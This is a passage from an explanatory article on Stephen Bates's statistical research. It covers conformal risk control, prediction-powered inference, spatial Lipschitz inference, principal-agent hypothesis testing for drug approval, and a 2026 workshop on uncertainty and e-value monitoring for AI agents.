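| Risk-controlling prediction sets, Hoeffding bound | 0.0% | 3.57 |
| Bayesian quadrature, 95% level | 5.11% | 3.04 |

The first row doesn't contradict the theorem behind conformal risk control, which bounds only the average risk. A similar pattern had already appeared in the polyp experiment, where the risk averaged 0.0987 with a standard deviation of 0.0114. If the results were roughly bell-shaped, about 45% of the splits came out above 0.10. Some of that spread is noise from the small test sets. Still, a user who reads "risk at most 10%" could easily miss that a single calibration has almost even odds of exceeding 10%, so the criticism is fair as a warning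 about how people use the method.

It is weaker as a case against the earlier high-probability methods, because Snell and Griffiths compared theirs with the simple Hoeffding bound and left out the sharper one that Bates and his colleagues had recommended four years earlier. It is unknown how much of the gap between 3.04 and 3.57 labels would remain with the sharper bound. Their theorem concerns the probability of a high risk given the observed losses. The 5.11% failure rate over repeated calibration sets is an experimental result, and the theorem doesn't establish that the rate would stay near 5% for every kind of data. Like the methods they criticize, theirs assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as the calibration set.

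### Models that choose their own data

That assumption fails when a model's predictions help determine which cases it will be used on. A protein engineer might train a model on measured proteins and then use it to design a new sequence with higher fitness, such as brighter fluorescence. The design algorithm searches for sequences with high predictions, and some predictions are high only because the model is wrong. The model's errors on the training proteins are then a poor guide to its error on the new one.

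In *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) use the term feedback covariate shift for cases where the training data determine which new inputs the model is used on, but the relationship between a protein's sequence and its fitness stays the same. Their solution builds on a method by Ryan Tibshirani, Barber, Candès and Ramdas that gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones. A sequence ten times as likely under the design algorithm as under the original sampling gets ten times its usual weight.

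Feedback complicates the weights, because different training data would have led the algorithm to propose different proteins. The method therefore tests each possible fitness value for the new protein by adding the protein to the data with that value. It then sets aside each protein in turn and calculates how likely the design algorithm would have been to propose it based on the others. The method keeps the fitness value if the new protein's error is not unusually large among the weighted errors.

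The resulting set contains the true fitness with the chosen probability, for any prediction model and any number of training proteins. But the engineer has to know the probability that the design algorithm proposes each sequence, and the general version requires fitting a model for every protein and every candidate value. The theorem also doesn't cover sequences that had no chance of appearing in the training data, which limits its use for designing very new proteins.

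### Wrong and missing labels

Calibration also depends on the labels. In *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) argued that random labeling mistakes are usually harmless. Noisy labels make a good model look worse, which raises the calibration scores and enlarges the prediction sets, so the sets still cover the true label. The researchers concluded that correcting for the noise is unnecessary unless its pattern is pathological.

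*Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) objects that this work shows the sets are safe but does not shrink them, even though they are often far larger than necessary. It proposes methods that adapt to the noise. The journal version of the original paper, by Einbinder, Feldman and colleagues (2024), has the more neutral title *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction*.

Missing labels can make the prediction sets too small. In *Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Labels*, Feldman, Bates and Romano (2026) removed labels from a survey of medical spending, more often for some kinds of people than for others. Sets calibrated on the remaining people contained the true value less often than the 90% target. Weighting the remaining people can correct this. If 80% of all labels remain but only 40% of those for people on low incomes, each remaining person on a low income should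 count double. But a new patient may not want to disclose their income. An earlier method works without it but still needs accurate weights for the calibration data, and with estimated weights it also missed the target.

The 2026 paper shows that large errors in the weights can be harmless if calibration without weights already covers enough cases, but that the weights have to be nearly right if it covers too few. The paper's alternative is to fill in each missing label with a deliberately noisy estimate, so that the calibration scores keep a realistic spread. This approach reached the target on the survey data. The paper also combines it with the weighted and unweighted approaches in a method that is valid if the assumptions of any one of them hold. When labels are missing, researchers generally can't tell from the data alone whether those assumptions hold.

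### Losses that rise and fall

Conformal risk control can fail badly when the loss is not monotone. "Conformal Risk Control" (2022) proves that the risk can then come arbitrarily close to the largest possible loss, whatever the target. The paper restores the guarantee by replacing the loss at each setting with the worst loss at that setting or any more cautious one, but this makes the method very cautious unless the original loss was almost monotone.

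Angelopoulos (2026) found a more general condition in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, which Bates did not co-author. The condition is based on stability, meaning how much adding or removing one calibration case changes the risk. If that change is at most β on average, the user can aim for α − β instead of α and keep the guarantee.

He tested this on a model that labels ImageNet photographs and can decline to answer when its confidence is low. The error rate among its answers is not monotone, because a stricter threshold can remove correct answers as well as wrong ones. With 1,000 calibration images, β was about 0.006. Accuracy was just under the 90% target with the uncorrected method and just above it with the corrected one, and Learn then Test was more conservative than both. For the share of false pixels in polyp images, β was only 0.00007, so the correction made almost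 no difference.

Angelopoulos estimated β by resampling the calibration data but did not prove that this estimate is reliable. Without such a proof, the corrected method has an exact guarantee only when the user knows a valid limit on β from theory.

All these methods also average over different kinds of cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues warned in *Learn then Test* that the errors could all fall on one group, such as people of one race or sex, and called balancing them an open problem of great importance. The 2026 paper makes some progress. Using 1,000 records from Florida, it adjusts a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend and nearly eliminates the average bias for three racial groups and both sexes at once. But predictions that are unbiased on average for a group can still be far off for many people in it, and the adjustment doesn't limit how often that happens.

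## Scientific inference, incentives and AI agents

Scientists often want one number about a whole population, such as the share of the Amazon rainforest lost since 2000. They may have satellite images of the entire forest but field measurements from only a few places. The field measurements alone give a valid estimate with a wide confidence interval. A model's predictions from the images give a much narrower interval, but if the model tends to mistake plantations for natural forest, the interval will be centered on the wrong number, and adding more images won't correct the error.

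### Prediction-powered inference

In *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues showed how to combine labeled and unlabeled data. Estimating an average from n labeled cases and N unlabeled ones takes three steps.

1. Average the model's predictions over the unlabeled cases.
2. On the labeled cases, average the prediction minus the true outcome. This measures how far the model overestimates.
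3. Subtract the second number from the first.

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the result. The standard error is

√(s²/n + t²/N),

where s is the standard deviation of the prediction errors and t is the standard deviation of the predictions.

Suppose a researcher has 100 labeled and 10,000 unlabeled cases. The outcome and the predictions each have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 0.2. The labeled cases alone give a standard error of 0.5/√100 = 0.050. Adding the predictions lowers it to √(0.04/100 + 0.25/10,000), or about 0.021. Without the predictions, the researcher would need about 588 labels to get the same standard error.

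A constant error does not affect the result. If the model overestimated every outcome by 0.3, step 2 would measure the 0.3 exactly and step 3 would remove it. The width of the interval depends on how much the errors vary from case to case, and the gain disappears when they vary about as much as the outcomes. With an error standard deviation of 0.6, the standard error in this example would be 0.060, larger than without a model. The gain also disappears when there are few unlabeled cases. With only 100 of them, even the good model gives a standard error of 0.054.

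One of the paper's applications uses AlphaFold, which predicts protein structure. Biologists wanted to know whether cells chemically modify proteins more often in disordered regions, which have no fixed shape. Angelopoulos and his colleagues had 10,803 data points with known labels. In each of 100 trials, they kept a random sample of the labels, hid the rest and estimated the odds ratio, which is above one if modifications are more common in disordered regions. Prediction-powered inference needed 316 labels to establish that the ratio was above one, while the classical method needed 799. Treating AlphaFold's predictions as measurements substantially overestimated the ratio and gave a confidence interval that was far too narrow. The reduction in labels was smaller in some other applications, such as a question about gene expression in yeast, where the method needed 764 labels instead of 900.

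The basic method assumes that the labeled and unlabeled cases come from the same distribution, and that the model was not trained on either. In five of the paper's seven applications, the researchers chose the labeled cases at random, so the first assumption held by design. But field measurements in a rainforest are more likely to come from places that people can reach. The paper has a version of the method for this kind of distribution shift, but the researcher has to know how much more common each kind of case is in one data set than in the other.

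Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that survey statisticians already had the formula for estimating an average, which is called the difference estimator. The new work extended the correction to medians, regression coefficients and many other quantities, with guarantees that hold for any prediction model.

### Weak predictors and expensive ones

*PPI++* (2023), by Angelopoulos, John Duchi and Tijana Zrnic, deals with inaccurate predictions by multiplying them by a weight λ. A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 uses only the labels. In the example with an error standard deviation of 0.6, the best weight is about 0.28, which gives a standard error of 0.048, compared with 0.060 for the original method and 0.050 for labels alone.

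The weighted method is never worse than using labels alone in large samples, but it can be in small ones, because the researcher has to estimate the weight from the same few labels. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated the error exactly for averages and found that the method helps only if the correlation between predictions and outcomes exceeds a level that depends on the number of labels.

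Bates returned to the subject with researchers at Google in *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a paper for ICLR 2026. The paper considers a researcher who has several prediction models with different prices. Its main example is the evaluation of AI systems, where other AI models, called autoraters, can grade answers more cheaply than humans but less reliably. The researcher has to decide which autoraters to run, on how many answers, and whether to run several on the same answer.

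The method first uses the labeled cases to estimate how the graders' scores vary together. It then calculates how many answers each combination of autoraters should grade, and how much weight to give their scores, to make the variance as small as the budget allows. If the researcher knew the true variances and covariances, no other method with the same budget could guarantee a smaller mean squared error for every distribution that has them.

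One experiment estimated how often people prefer the chatbot Claude 2.1 to a version of GPT-4. The researchers had 250 human judgments and two autoraters, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. Among the existing methods, using Flash alone worked best on a small budget, and using both models worked best on a large one. Using Pro alone was never best, because its grades cost more than Flash's and correlated no better with human judgments. The new method had a lower error than any of the existing methods at every budget.

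In another experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro checked mathematical solutions after 125, 250, 375 or 500 words of reasoning. Longer reasoning brought its grades more in line with the correct ones but did not generally reduce their systematic bias. The correction based on labeled cases removed that bias at little cost.

In a third experiment, on the accuracy of AI-written biographies, the 95% intervals contained the true value only about 94% of the time at large budgets. The method uses the labeled cases twice, to choose the weights and to compute the estimate, which introduces some bias in small samples. The problem did not appear when Cowen-Breen and colleagues used 1,000 labeled cases instead of 250.

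### Associations across a map

Random sampling is often impossible when data come from fixed places. A researcher may have figures on air pollution and birth weight for some municipalities and want to know how the two are related in others. The usual approach is to fit a straight line and report a confidence interval for its slope.

MIT News' *New method improves the reliability of statistical estimations* explains that such intervals generally rely on three assumptions. The first is that the data are independent draws, but the US Environmental Protection Agency considers its other air sensors when deciding where to place each one. The second is that the model is correct, though few real relationships are exactly linear. The third is that the places with data are similar to the places of interest, but pollution monitors tend to be in cities, and the researcher may be asking about the countryside.

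Burt, Berlinghieri and colleagues (2025), in *Lipschitz-Driven Inference*, replaced these assumptions with the assumption that the expected outcome changes smoothly, by at most a chosen amount, L, per kilometer. Bates wrote the paper, titled *Smooth Sailing* at NeurIPS 2025, with Tamara Broderick's group at MIT. The method estimates the slope of the line that best summarizes the true relationship at the places of interest, without assuming that the relationship is itself a straight line.

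1. For each place of interest, borrow the outcome from the nearest place with data.
2. Fit a line to the borrowed outcomes, using the pollution levels or other features of the places of interest.
3. Find the largest bias in the slope that L allows, and call it B.
4. Extend the interval on each side by B plus a margin for random noise.

In the paper's tree cover example, L is 0.2 percentage points per kilometer, so expected tree cover at a location can differ by at most two percentage points from that at the nearest measurement if the two are 10 kilometers apart. Step 3 finds the combination of such differences that would distort the slope the most. If B is zero, the noise margin for a 95% interval is the usual 1.96 standard errors. The margin falls toward 1.645 standard errors as B grows, because a large bias in one direction makes it very unlikely that the estimate misses on the other side.

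The resulting interval contains the true slope at least 95% of the time if L is large enough, the noise is normal with a known, constant variance, and the features are fixed functions of location. If the researcher has to estimate that variance, the guarantee holds only as the amount of data grows. The condition on features suits elevation or rainfall better than demographic data, which vary between people in the same place.

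In a simulation with 300 locations, three standard methods, including ordinary least squares, had zero coverage whenever the places of interest were shifted away from the data, meaning their intervals never contained the true slope. A Gaussian process model matched the new method in reaching 95% coverage, but its intervals were much wider. In a second simulation with 10,000 locations, none of the three competing methods that could handle that much data exceeded 30% coverage, even without a shift. More data made their intervals narrower without moving them closer to the true slope.

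The test on real data used tree cover in the United States. The researchers estimated how tree cover relates to aridity, elevation and steepness at 133 places in the West, using data from 170 places across the country, including the West. They repeated this 250 times, choosing the 170 places at random each time. Only the new method's confidence intervals reached 95% coverage for all three features. For steepness, no other method exceeded 54%.

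These results depend on L, which the researcher has to choose from knowledge of the subject. If L is too small, the calculated B may be smaller than the real bias, and the guarantee no longer holds. In the tree cover test, halving L to 0.1 lowered the coverage for aridity to 89%, and smaller values also gave low coverage. In the first simulation, coverage stayed at 100% even with L at 0.1, when the correct value was about 2.8, because a small L makes real variation look like noise, which widens the other part of the interval. This protection is unreliable, so Burt and colleagues recommend choosing a plausible L and then increasing it. In the tree cover test, the intervals became noticeably wider only when L was above 0.5.

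### Approval rules that deter useless trials

Companies, unlike trees, respond to the way statisticians analyze them. For example, a drug company decides whether to pay for a clinical trial based partly on the test that the regulator will apply to the results. In *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022) analyze this with an economic model in which the regulator is the principal, who sets the terms, and the company is the better-informed agent, who knows whether its drug works.

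In their example, a trial costs $10 million and a useless drug has a 5% chance of approval. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that tests a useless drug loses $5 million on average. If approval is worth $1 billion, it makes an average profit of $40 million. If companies then test 20 useless drugs for every effective one, and effective drugs have an 80% chance of approval, an average of one useless drug is approved for every 0.8 effective ones. This means 56% of approved drugs are useless, even though each test has a false alarm rate of only 5%.

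The simplest remedy is to keep the chance of approving a useless drug below the cost of the trial divided by the value of approval. For the $1 billion drug, that limit is 1%. At 0.5%, a trial of a useless drug loses $5 million on average. For the $100 million drug, the limit is 10%, so the usual 5% threshold rejects more good drugs than is necessary to deter trials of useless ones. The economist Aleksey Tetenov proposed a threshold of this kind in 2016.

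But a regulator may not know what approval is worth. Bates and his colleagues therefore let the company propose, before the trial, a license that caps its profit according to the results. The regulator accepts any proposal under which a useless drug would earn, on average, no more than the trial costs. For a $10 million trial, the company could ask for a $1 billion cap if the results are so strong that a useless drug would achieve them only 1% of the time. Alternatively, it could ask for a $500 million cap for those results and a $100 million cap for weaker ones that a useless drug would achieve another 5% of the time, since 0.01 × $500 million + 0.05 × $100 million is also $10 million.

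Dividing the license's value by the trial's cost gives an e-value, a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. A $1 billion license for a $10 million trial corresponds to an e-value of 100. The chance that a useless drug reaches an e-value of 100 is at most 1%, because otherwise the average would be above 1. The limit on the average both makes trials of useless drugs unprofitable and controls false approvals.

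In the paper's basic model, a company that knows how well its drug works and cares only about average profit does best with an all-or-nothing license. This is equivalent to the most powerful classical test, with a threshold equal to the trial's cost divided by the value of approval. The company therefore chooses the right threshold out of self-interest, so the regulator doesn't need to know what approval is worth.

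Bates and his colleagues also proved that only terms of this kind protect the regulator in the worst case. If trials of useless drugs lose money, companies don't run them, however many useless drugs there are. But when companies can profit from such trials, approvals do more harm than good overall if almost all candidate drugs are useless.

The paper applies the argument to three simplified versions of the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) rules. The table shows a company's average profit from testing a drug it knows to be useless, if the trials cost $50 million in total.

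| Rule | Chance of approving a useless drug | Approval worth $1 billion | Approval worth $10 billion | Approval worth $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two trials, both significant | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | $13 million |
| One trial with a stricter threshold | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | $450 million |
| Two trials, at least one significant | 4.94% | −$1 million | $444 million | $4.9 billion |

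The last rule is looser than the FDA's usual practice, although the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one trial with a significant result and one without. The assumed cost of $50 million is low for late-stage trials, because a company that wanted to bluff would choose cheap ones. The calculation also leaves out lawsuits, reputational damage, and insurers who refuse to pay much for a drug with weak evidence. Companies rarely know that a drug is useless. The table supports a warning against much looser standards for very profitable drugs, but it isn't evidence that companies already run trials of drugs they know are useless.

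The licenses would be hard to introduce because the FDA does not control drug prices or profits. A stricter threshold for more profitable drugs would avoid that problem, but the regulator would again have to estimate what approval is worth.

*Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (2026) lists the paper as forthcoming in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*. Bates and his coauthors have also used a company's decision to pay for a trial as information about its private beliefs, according to *Truthful and Admissible Principal--Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (2026). Other researchers have extended the model to risk-averse companies and to regulators that deal with many different companies, according to *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026).

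### Stated views on AI

Bates expects AI models to help people understand complex patterns in nature and society, but says he is concerned about their reliability. He argues that deep neural networks work best on data such as images and language, but that standard statistical tools do not apply to them. This leaves researchers with few established methods for calculating a confidence interval for a prediction or limiting the share of false discoveries across many decisions. He wants to build tools that let researchers draw statistically sound conclusions when they use these models.

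He held a similar view before he came to MIT. According to Wonderfest's 2021 profile, he believed that useful artificial intelligence would require computer systems to "know what they don't know". Bates is not known to have commented publicly on catastrophic AI risk or AI policy, or to have signed an open letter about AI.

More recently, he has helped bring these questions to AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps. He co-organized *Statistical Frameworks for Uncertainty in Agentic Systems*, a workshop held in Seoul on 11 July 2026 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). His co-organizers were Aymeric Dieuleveut, Mahmoud Hegazy, Maxim Panov, Aaditya Ramdas and Tijana Zrnic. The six organizers aimed to connect people who build agents with statisticians who work on guarantees for finite samples. Topics included risk control for agents' outputs, rules for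 when an agent should stop or decline to answer, and prediction-powered inference with machine-generated labels.

The organizers also asked for work on monitoring agents continuously. If a supervisor runs an ordinary 5% test after every action, the chance of at least one false alarm over a long task is far more than 5%. E-values can avoid this. If each new e-value is valid given everything that came before, the supervisor can multiply them as the agent works and raise an alarm if the product reaches 20. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is then at most 5%, however often the supervisor checks.

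They also discussed how to combine guarantees for separate steps into one for the whole task. If an agent takes ten steps, each with an error rate of at most 5%, the simplest method, adding the rates, guarantees only that at least half of all runs will be error-free. If errors were independent and occurred at a 5% rate, about 60% of runs would be error-free, but an agent's early mistakes often cause later ones.
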